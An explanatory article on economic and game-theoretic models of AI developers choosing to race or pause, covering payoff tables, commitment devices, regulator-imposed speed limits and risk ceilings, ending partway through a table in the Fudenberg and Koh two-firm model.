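# Staged deployment and pause rules for competing AI developers

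## Deployment and pause rules, and why rivals can settle into different outcomes

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide how fast to develop them and how widely to release them. A staged deployment or pause rule ties those decisions to observed conditions, such as safety test results. Under such a rule, a developer might keep a new model inside the company until its safeguards pass inspection, then open it to a few outside testers, release it to the public some weeks later, and withdraw it if somebody finds a serious fault. A rule can also require a developer to slow or stop training more capable models.

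Economists have modelled research races since the late 1970s, and deliberately slowing an AI race has recently moved from theory into public debate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival firms voiced support, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a similar open letter, and critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect incumbents. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes this debate and the obstacle to a slowdown, which is that a firm that slows down has no guarantee that its rivals will too. The same technology, profits and dangers can support either a lasting race or lasting restraint, so a rule for competing developers has to do more than set the right speed.

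### The parts of a rule

A state-contingent rule sets the pace of development or the breadth of release according to observed conditions. It must specify what to observe, which levels of activity are available, what moves a developer from one level to another, and who decides.

The "state" is the set of observed conditions, which might include scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, the quality of safeguards, recent incidents, or the lead over competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on a single number: how far the most capable firm's systems exceed the safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle. This number is hard to measure because there is no agreed scale for comparing capability with safety.

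The usual levels of release are internal use, access for selected testers, and general availability. The usual levels of development are full speed, slowed, and paused. Stepping down means moving towards narrower release or slower development, and stepping up means the reverse.

Trigger conditions start a pause and release conditions end it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two public appeals with different release conditions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. That pause would have ended after six months whether or not safety had improved. In October 2025 the same organisation called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human performance in virtually every economic domain, until scientists broadly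 agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. This release condition depends on scientific agreement and public support instead of a date, but somebody has to declare that it has been met.

The conditions for pausing and restarting need not match. A rule might require a pause after one failed test but allow a restart only after several passes and an outside review. This difference prevents a developer from stopping and restarting with every new result, but it also lengthens the pause, which gives a rival with a looser rule more time to pull ahead.

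A company executive, a board, an outside assessor or a regulator may apply the rule. Companies often publish their own rules as if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt specified safeguards, or to pause, if a stated capability appears. A company that judges whether it has met its own release conditions has an incentive to decide that it has when a competitor launches something better.

A rule can require a firm to pause development without restricting deployment, or the reverse. A firm that pauses training stops adding to its capability, but the models it has already released stay in use. Fudenberg and Koh account for this in their hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. If the best existing systems are above the safety threshold when a pause begins, the danger continues until safety catches up. A firm that restricts deployment shuts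 out users while its researchers continue their work. It gives up revenue now but keeps its place in the race, and its rivals can no longer judge its progress from its products.

Formal models often treat deployment rules and pause rules as the same thing. Roussel and colleagues model both capability checks and staged deployment as slowing developers down, and their players can only race or pause completely. Results from such a model are relevant to a moratorium, but they do not carry over directly to a company that keeps training and only restricts access.

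### A game with a penalty for racing

Suppose two firms each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace or to race. Pacing means developing no faster than safety improves, and pausing when development gets ahead of safety. Racing means developing as fast as possible whatever the risk. The table gives one firm's payoff in arbitrary units, and its rival faces the same table. The letter f stands for what racing costs a firm, such as a fine or a lost contract.

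| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 | 0 |
| Firm races | 6 − f | 2 − f |

A firm's best response is the choice that yields it the most, given what its rival does. If the rival paces, pacing yields 5 and racing yields 6 − f, so racing is the best response when f is below 1. If the rival races, pacing yields 0 and racing yields 2 − f, so pacing is the best response only when f is above 2. The firms are in equilibrium when each one's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so none can gain by changing its choice alone.

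When f is below 1, racing is a firm's best response to anything its rival does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. When f is above 2, pacing is always the best response, and mutual pacing is the only equilibrium. Between 1 and 2, the best response is to copy the rival, so mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria. At f = 1.5, each firm's payoff is 5 if both pace and 0.5 if both race, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.

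In this middle range, whether a firm paces or races depends on q, the probability it assigns to its rival pacing. At f = 1.5, pacing has an expected payoff of 5q and racing has one of 4.5q + 0.5(1 − q), or 4q + 0.5, so pacing is better when q is above one half. For any penalty f in the range, the cutoff is 2 − f, so a larger penalty lowers the confidence a firm needs in its rival, even though it doesn't rule out racing. At f = 1.1 a firm must be more than 90 percent sure that its rival will pace before it will do the same, while at f = 1.9 a little over 10 percent is enough.

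### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

When f is below 1, the table is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paced. When f is between 1 and 2, the firms face a coordination problem called a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will turn up.

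Assurance means giving a firm good reason to believe that its rival will pace, such as an inspection or a record of past restraint. It can be enough by itself in the coordination problem, because a firm whose confidence passes the cutoff will pace out of self-interest. It achieves nothing in the dilemma. At f = 0.5, a firm that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 from pacing and 5.5 from racing, so it will race unless the payoffs change.

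Researchers disagree about which game the real race resembles. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the US research organisation RAND, fit both games into one model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of arriving first. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected winnings. If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is larger, they are in a coordination game. For example, if A − B is 10 and x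 is 0.3, the dividing line is a cost of 2.

In this model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the cost c is. A country whose rival is accelerating bears c whatever it does, so it accelerates too, to improve its odds of arriving first. The penalty f in the table works differently because it falls only on a firm that races, not on one that paces. A shared danger can make mutual restraint stable, but if one party's restraint does nothing to reduce that danger, the danger alone won't lead either party to leave a race that has already started.

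*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that whether the race is a stag hunt depends on the probability that whoever builds superintelligence first fails to align it with human aims and causes a catastrophe. In a stag hunt, each side does better to pause if its rival pauses. If neither side builds, both score zero, so building while the rival pauses is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of catastrophe times its badness. The race becomes a stag hunt at a probability of 50 percent if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. How much a side would hate to lose doesn't affect these thresholds, because they assume the rival has paused. One reader objected that the ratio may look less lopsided to the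 people in charge, for whom rapid superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the opposite view, that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium even though all parties would gain from coordinated restraint. Part of its argument is that leaders see the loss of market position or sovereignty as certain and immediate, and a catastrophe as uncertain and distant, so their aversion to risk pushes them to speed up. In the table's terms, the claim is that decision-makers act as if f were below 1. That may be true of many of them, but evidence or an accident could change their perceptions. For firms, the claim also assumes that there is no outside penalty, and a government can impose one on a company far more easily than on another state.

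Firms can sustain pacing even in a true dilemma if they play it repeatedly with no known end. With f at zero in the table, each firm could adopt a grim trigger strategy, pacing until its rival races and then racing forever. A firm that races first gains 6 instead of 5 once, then receives 2 instead of 5 in every later round. This threat is enough to keep it pacing if it values a payoff in the next round at least a quarter as much as the same payoff now. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, so firms with long horizons face a coordination problem across rounds even when each single round is a dilemma.

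Abraham and colleagues add two warnings. First, if every firm knows which round is the last, all of them will race in it. Firms then can't deter racing in the round before by threatening to race later, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Second, the arrival of AGI ends the game, so restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and when firms earn more in the meantime from mutual caution than from mutual acceleration. If firms believe AGI is close, the threat of retaliation weakens at the point when the stakes are highest.

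### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents breaking a promise. A firm might deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if the firm races. In the table, the deposit acts as an extra penalty on that firm only. At f = 1.5, a deposit above 0.5 makes pacing the firm's best response whatever its rival does, and the rival, knowing this, does best to pace too.

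If only one firm makes a deposit at f = 0.5, it paces and gets nothing while its rival races and collects 5.5. So either both firms need a commitment device, or one needs to make a binding promise to pace provided the other does. A firm making that promise must be able to see what the other is doing, which inspection allows. Unlike a commitment device, inspection changes what each firm knows but leaves the payoffs the same.

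*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) combines inspection with penalties in a repeated game among many developers. The proposal includes random audits, sanctions for cheats, and staged deployment, which here means that developers advance together from one agreed capability milestone to the next. In Young's formula, the probability of cheating falls as audits become more frequent, sanctions become heavier, and the interval between milestones becomes longer. Young supports the formula with an intuition rather than a derivation, and assumes that audits catch 80 percent of the cheats they examine. The paper is therefore more useful for its list of mechanisms than for any estimate of how well they would perform.

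### Expectations and starting points

A situation has multiple equilibria when the same conditions support more than one self-sustaining set of strategies, as in the table at f = 1.5. The outcome then depends partly on what people expect others to do. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that when societies adopt AI, the same agents and incentives usually allow many stable arrangements, some much better than others, and that details such as the timing or scale of a deployment may determine which one takes hold.

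A system can have more than one steady state, meaning a condition that persists once reached, even without rivals. Which one it ends up in depends on where it starts. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a case in which nobody has to guess what anyone else will do, and AI assistance that substitutes for human effort wears down people's capacity to adapt. Above a certain threshold, that capacity recovers when the assistance stops. Below it, the capacity decays to nothing even after AI use returns to its original level, and only deliberate retraining or protected practice restores it. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), the long-run outcome also depends on the initial levels of adoption and skill, and a temporary change in conditions can have a permanent effect if it moves a population across the boundary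 between outcomes.

Past choices can also constrain a lone decision-maker who chooses well at every step. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (2025) describes one whose best level of automation depends on the level already in place, because adjustment is costly. Small shocks produce no change. An observer who saw such a firm keep its speed after a minor warning might conclude that it was racing its competitors, when it would have done the same without any.

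The two problems need different remedies. A policymaker who faces two steady states has to change the underlying condition by retraining staff, finishing the safety work or withdrawing a model. If the problem is two equilibria, a change in beliefs may be enough, and beliefs can shift quickly in either direction without any change in the technology. An AI race may have both problems at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, racing and pacing can each last under identical conditions, and even under the pacing strategies, a leader that starts far enough above the safety threshold never stops.

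### From a single choice to a race over time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early static model. Each team receives a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and every team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, then two teams each choose a safety level of one half and five teams each choose one fifth. Greater hostility between teams raises the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Counterintuitively, the danger also rises when teams know more about who is ahead.

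The RAND model assumes that a disaster can be no worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption and find that rivals can face a coordination problem, in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Their formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little doubt about the technology and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced. A mutual pause is then stable once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, while a mutual race stays stable until the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. Above that level, each state pauses even if its rival races, because a state that pauses may still win and would then win safely. The RAND model excludes that possibility. The 15 percent figure comes from Roussel and colleagues' reading of expert surveys, so these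 cutoffs illustrate the mechanism and should not be treated as forecasts.

In the same model, when one state is ahead, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A rule designed for two equal competitors would not cover this case. Assuring the laggard that the leader will show restraint does not help, because the laggard already expects it.

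Except in the repeated games, all of these players choose only once. Later models let them observe and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh allow a firm to change speed at any moment, so a firm deciding whether to sprint must consider how its rival will react. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. It also considers firms that are slow to observe each other or unsure whether their rivals are rational. In one version, some danger remains after the firms stop. A higher but constant risk then prolongs the race, because a firm that faces the danger whether or not it stops has less of a future to protect. Only a risk that grows with each further advance gives it a reason to stop. If firms can restart, the threat of resuming can sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop than when stopping is permanent.

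## A speed limit set by one policymaker for one firm

Even when a developer has no rivals, a regulator must decide how fast the developer may go before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this case in *Technology Speed Limits*, whereas Koh's models with Fudenberg involve races between developers. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up its technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

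### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

People learn about a new technology in two ways. They learn by doing when they scale it up, for instance by giving it to more users, and observe the effects. They learn by waiting when they hold the scale fixed while researchers run tests and slow side effects emerge. Learning by doing risks entrenching something harmful, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

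*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns by waiting. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that may turn out to be harmful. Every month without a disaster makes people more confident that the new technology is safe, however many sectors have switched. A sector should adopt it once the immediate gain exceeds μλη times the loss a disaster would cause there. Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If η were zero, there would be no reason to hold back a technology that already performed better. When η is above zero, adoption should be gradual, usually accelerating as confidence grows. If the potential damage is large, adoption should be slower when the technology improves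 faster, because greater capability makes a disaster worse.

Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators learn about harms from real use. Regulators then learn nothing from delay, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo put both kinds of learning into one model and let them interact, since a side effect might appear only after many people have used a system for a long time.

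### A two-period example

Suppose a technology is dangerous with probability 0.3. Each unit deployed earns society 1 per period if the technology is safe and loses 2 if it is dangerous. At most two units can be deployed, and none can be withdrawn. Future payoffs count as much as present ones. Any information arrives at the end of the first period, in time for the second decision.

A unit earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 per period, so releasing both units at once yields 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 over the two periods. The firm cannot act on anything it learns during that time, because it can neither expand the release nor withdraw it.

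Suppose that releasing one unit reveals whether the technology is safe. The first period yields 0.1. In the second period, the firm expands to two units if the technology is safe and must keep the one it released if it is dangerous, for an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 and a total of 0.9 over both periods. If the firm waits instead and waiting reveals whether the technology is safe, it deploys two units in the second period only if the technology is safe, which yields 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If waiting reveals nothing, its best option is to release both units in the second period, which yields 0.2.

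Waiting is better than the one-unit trial only if its chance of revealing the truth exceeds 7 in 12, or about 58 percent. The trial can be worthwhile even when a unit loses money on average, because it provides information. If waiting reveals nothing, the trial has a positive expected value until the probability of danger reaches 3 in 7, or about 43 percent, although each unit has a negative expected return once that probability exceeds one third.

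A firm may rank these choices differently. The last column shows the payoffs for a firm that receives all the gains but bears only half the losses, so it loses 1 per period from a dangerous unit.

| First-period choice | Society | Firm bearing half the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Release two units | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Release one unit, which reveals the truth | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 1.4 | 1.4 |
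| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Society would most like to wait if it can learn something by waiting, while this firm would release everything at once. The firm has the same beliefs as society but chooses differently because other people bear half the harm.

### The cap and its guarantee

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the technology is either beneficial or dangerous, and x(t) is its level in period t. Society's payoff v rises with the level if the technology is beneficial and falls if it is dangerous. The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing, convex function with g(0) = 0. Convexity means the firm weighs gains at least as heavily, relative to losses, as society does. This could be because outsiders bear some of the harm or the firm takes an outsized share of the benefits.

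The regulator knows neither g nor what the firm learns. It knows only that the firm sees everything the regulator sees, and perhaps more. It can impose any schedule of taxes and subsidies that depends on the firm's path so far and on the regulator's own observations. The speed limit is a very simple schedule, in which c(t) is the cap in period t:

charge(t) = 0 if x(t) ≤ c(t), and infinite if x(t) > c(t).

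To find the cap, c(t), the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. In the example, if releasing one unit would reveal whether the technology is safe and waiting would not, the cap is one unit in the first period. It rises to two in the second if the technology proves safe and stays at one if it doesn't. The cap depends only on what the regulator observes, so the firm can't raise it by making exaggerated claims. The cap limits the level at each date, not how fast the firm gets there, so a firm that has held back may jump straight to the current cap. In the full model, a firm also learns while scaling up within a period and can stop as soon as bad news arrives.

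Let W(R, I, g) be society's expected total payoff under rule R when the firm has information I and preferences g. Let W* be what the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that

min over I and g of W(cap, I, g) = W* = max over R of [min over I and g of W(R, I, g)].

The cap guarantees society at least W*, no matter what the firm learns or which preferences in the allowed class it has, and no other rule can guarantee more.

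No rule can do better, because the firm might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows. In that case, the regulator could have chosen any path the firm takes, so society can't get more than W* from it.

The harder part is to show that society never gets less. A firm that always goes up to the cap follows the regulator's own plan, which yields W*. If it stops short, it does so by choice, since going up to the cap would incur no tax. The firm cares relatively more about gains and less about losses than society does, so if caution is worthwhile for the firm, it is worthwhile for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo express this as an inequality in which society's gain from a lower level is at least 1/g′(0) times the firm's gain, where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero. They then extend the comparison over time, because a firm may hold back now to avoid a commitment it might regret later.

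The example shows how private information can help. Under the one-unit cap, a firm that knows no more than the regulator releases one unit, and society gets 0.9. If the firm privately knows the truth from the start, it releases nothing when the technology is dangerous and as much as the cap allows in both periods when it is safe, so society gets 0.7 × (1 + 2) = 2.1.

A tax is less reliable because the regulator can't set it correctly without knowing what share of the losses the firm bears. Suppose only the last period remains and the firm puts the probability of danger at p. Another unit is worth 1 − 3p to society, so it is worth adding only if p is below one third. A firm that bears half the losses earns 1 − 2p from the unit, so a tax of one third makes it stop at the right point. A firm that bears none of the losses earns 1 − p, so under the same tax it would keep expanding until p reached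 two thirds.

Even when the regulator knows the firm's preferences, a tax can fail because of uncertainty about learning. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which uses an earlier model where the firm learns only by doing, works out the worst case for a tax proportional to research and development. In that case, the firm learns nothing at first. Later, the absence of bad news makes it just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The resulting harm can be arbitrarily large. A hard quota prevents this, and the firm pays no tax on additional development below the quota, so bad news can still persuade it to stop early.

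The regulator calculates the cap from its initial beliefs, its estimate of the harm and its understanding of its own evidence, and the guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes in these. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where to set actual limits, who should decide, and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they wrote that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 looked premature in hindsight, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. A regulator setting a cap in 2023 would not have had that evidence.

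### Why the regulator would keep the cap later

A rule that looks best today may look worse once the firm has responded to it. If the firm expects the regulator to give way, it may even change its behaviour to bring that about. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could replace the remainder of the rule with something at least as good against every possible firm and better against some. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also achieves the best worst-case guarantee over both learning and preferences. (Fixed payments that don't affect the firm's choices make no difference.)

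Any other rule that achieves the same guarantee needs the same hard limit, because a firm with a large enough appetite for risk would otherwise exceed it. The rule also can't make reaching the limit more expensive than stopping short, because a firm with little to gain would then hold back a technology that society wants. The regulator could still pay the firm to reach the limit.

Suppose that in the example the regulator offers a bonus of 3 for releasing the first unit. A firm that knows no more than the regulator releases one unit with or without the bonus, so society still gets the guaranteed 0.9. But a firm that privately knows the technology is dangerous now releases it too, because the bonus exceeds the 2 it loses over the two periods. Society loses 4 in that case. With a fully informed firm, society's average payoff across safe and dangerous technologies is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9,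 instead of 2.1 without the bonus.

The regulator would therefore want to cancel the bonus before the firm decides, which helps if the firm is informed and does no harm if it isn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this reasoning backwards from the last period and the highest level, removing every payment that encourages the firm to expand, until only a cap remains, with no charge or reward below it.

The regulator therefore needs no commitment device to stop it from rewriting the rule, as long as its goals stay the same and it can enforce the cap. The proof doesn't cover a new government with different priorities or a regulator that gives in to lobbying.

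### Pauses without withdrawals

In this model, the cap controls when the firm may raise x(t). The firm can pause by holding x(t) constant, but it can't reduce it. This suits the development of knowledge because, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) remark, people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

Some deployments are easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off access to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files people have already downloaded. Even a hosted model may be hard to withdraw if customers have reorganized their work around it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of ChatGPT in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if it became clear that it was harming learning. Switching off a model also doesn't undo a cyberattack already carried out with it.

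Some rules provide for withdrawal. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm publicly or withdraw it.

Being able to withdraw a release can reverse the ranking in the two-period example. Suppose that any release reveals the truth and that the firm can then withdraw without further loss. Releasing both units yields 0.2 in the first period and 1.4 in the second, or 1.6 in total. A one-unit trial yields 1.5, and informative waiting, which reveals the truth without a release, still yields 1.4. If withdrawal fails with probability η, full release yields 1.6 − 1.2η and the trial yields 1.5 − 0.6η. All three choices are equal when η is one sixth. Full release is best when η is lower, and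 informative waiting is best when it is higher. A regulator using this reasoning would set a tighter cap on downloadable models than on hosted ones, even if both were equally likely to be dangerous, because downloadable models are harder to withdraw.

### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Waiting can also make a technology safer by giving people time to develop protections. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate over time, but the regulator needs to know that rate to calculate the cap. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is.

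Gan's regulator commits to a rule for one AI lab, and the lab obeys. The lab divides its growing computing power, or compute, among serving customers, improving capability and researching safety. With F for capability and S for accumulated safety knowledge, the monthly hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model at the present level of capability, and the term with k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger, unfamiliar model. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts but leaves the first. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both dangers. How fast S grows depends on the compute used for safety research and on how productive that research is, which is unknown.

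A risk ceiling limits the hazard rate. A deadline limits how many months later any capability milestone may arrive than it would with development at full speed. The deadline is meant to keep the lab from losing its lead over a rival.

A ceiling on the hazard rate leaves the length of the delay uncertain, because the lab can't advance until it has enough safety knowledge. Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A ceiling of 0.0492 a month delays the lab by 12 months if the productivity of safety research matches Gan's central estimate. The delay grows to 25 months at half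 that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

A regulator who sets a deadline can meet it but can't be certain of the risk. Fixing the shares of compute fixes the dates of progress, however productive safety research is. For example, a rule that reserves 25 percent of compute for safety and allows 7.7 percent for capability research delays the lab by exactly a year. If safety research turns out to be useless, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab operates each dangerous model for longer and gains no protection.

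The regulator can promise both the ceiling and a 12-month deadline only if it can rule out very low productivity. Without protection, operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so S must reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. At the central estimate, a lab devoting all its compute to safety could add at most 0.236 a month to S, so it would need 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the central estimate, no rule, even an adaptive one, can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline.

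Gan also constructs a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central estimate. The lab spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original path of capability research with one eighth of its compute instead of one half and devote the rest to safety. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan doesn't establish whether any rule can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the central estimate.

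The ceiling alone allows much more risk than the 8 percent figure might suggest. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk under the policy is lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time and reaches it only at the end.

The benefit of a pause depends on when it starts. If the lab later resumes the same development path, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard by about mA − w for each month it lasts, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model while waiting. With the usual level of safety effort, a month's pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, but pausing after month 15.9 increases it. A rule that triggers a pause only once danger is clear could therefore start it when little of the benefit remains.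 However, the best starting date moves to month 9.2 if safety research triples in productivity as capability grows and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete.

These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's modelling choices. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The calculation still shows what regulators would need to measure before making both promises.

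### Assumptions that involve a single firm

These models rely on several simplifications that may not hold when developers compete.

- One firm controls the level of the technology, so a cap on that firm also limits the danger to society. This fails if another developer can go past the cap.
- The firm's payoff depends on its own level and on whether the technology is dangerous. Waiting may postpone its profits, but no competitor can take its customers in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo need this assumption to show that a firm's voluntary caution also benefits society.
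- Learning by doing comes from the firm's own activity. It can't let a rival take the risk of an early release and then learn from the result.
- The regulator chooses one development path. It doesn't have to decide which firm may advance first or how to divide a total limit among several firms.
- The regulator can observe the firm's level and make exceeding the cap prohibitively expensive. A developer in another country might be beyond its reach.
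- Acemoglu and Lensman have many sectors adopting the technology, but none of them affects how fast it improves, so nobody adopts early to win a race.
- Gan represents the rival by a fixed number of months. The rival doesn't speed up when it sees the lab pause, and it doesn't slow down in return.

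## A two-firm model in which racing and pacing can both last

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each control their own speed, with no regulator. Each firm sees its rival's progress immediately and cares only about its own profits. Whether racing, pacing or both can last depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety.

### Capability, safety and profits

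Firm i's capability is A_i and its rival's is A_j. Each firm can raise its capability at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). The safety threshold X rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm's capability therefore grows faster than X at full speed and at the same rate as X at speed g.

The hazard of a disaster depends on D, the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold. The less capable firm adds nothing to the hazard, even if it is also above the threshold. The hazard is zero when D is zero or less. It may jump to a positive level as soon as D exceeds zero, and from there it stays constant or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

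Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j).

A firm's profits rise by about α percent when its own capability rises by 0.01, and fall by about β percent when its rival's capability rises by the same amount. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same speed, and the growth rate is α − β times that speed. Firms discount future profits at the rate r.

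The numerical case below has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The units are arbitrary and none of the numbers is an estimate. Each payoff is the expected total of a firm's discounted profits, divided by its initial profit rate.

### The racing and pacing strategies

Fudenberg and Koh begin with strategies that depend only on the current state, which consists of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. A pair of these strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium if each is a best response to the other from every possible state.

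The racing strategy is to develop at full speed in every state. The pacing strategy is more complicated:

| Firm's position | Speed under the pacing strategy |
|---|---|
| Behind its rival | Full speed until it catches up |
| Tied below the threshold | Full speed up to the threshold |
| Tied on the threshold | g |
| Tied a short way above the threshold | Pause until safety catches up, then g |
| Tied far above the threshold | Full speed |
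| Ahead of its rival | Whatever is most profitable, given that the rival is racing to catch up |

A leader can let its rival catch up by moving at speed g if it is on the threshold, or by pausing if it is above the threshold. It can start doing this immediately, race for a while first, or race forever.

Under a pacing strategy, the follower races. Its progress creates no danger because it isn't at the frontier, and its readiness to race deters the other firm from sprinting. If one of two tied firms speeds up, the other falls behind and races as well, so the sprint brings no lasting lead. It only takes both firms further above the threshold, where they have to wait for safety to catch up.

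### Why low hazards rule out pacing

Suppose the firms are tied on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without any danger, and each firm's payoff is

P = 1/[r − g(α − β)],

which is 0.4 in the numerical case. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms are exposed to disaster. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, each firm's payoff is

R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ],

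or 1/(2 + λ) in the numerical case.

If the hazard rises with distance, no single λ describes the whole race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the firms. It is an average of the hazards along the race, weighted by how much each date contributes to profits, so dangers far in the future count for less.

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). This lower cutoff is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing, and it is 0.5 in the numerical case. When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, joint pacing can't last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least R by racing. It gets R if the rival also races and more if the rival is slower.

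Firms below the lower cutoff are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would earn more if both raced than if both paced. Inspections and mutual promises don't help if neither firm wants both to pace.

### Why high hazards rule out racing

Now suppose a firm is ahead, on the threshold, and its rival will always race. If the leader slows to speed g, it avoids all danger for as long as it stays ahead. Its own progress slows but its rival's doesn't, so it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This amount is the upper cutoff for the effective hazard, and it equals 1 in the numerical case. When the hazard is above the cutoff, the leader prefers to slow down temporarily, even though it knows the race will resume when its rival catches up, so racing in every state is no longer an equilibrium.

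This argument works only for a firm with a lead. If a firm is tied with a committed racer, slowing down leaves the danger unchanged, because the rival then sets the frontier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the whole race. Its catastrophe term is the same in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying, and a larger catastrophe deters no one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the reasoning applies to a follower but not to a leader, whose speed determines how far the frontier rises above safety.

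The table compares the payoffs at three constant hazards. The fourth column gives the payoff, 1/(r + β − gα), of a leader on the threshold that paces while its rival races and never catches up.

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Strategies in equilibrium |
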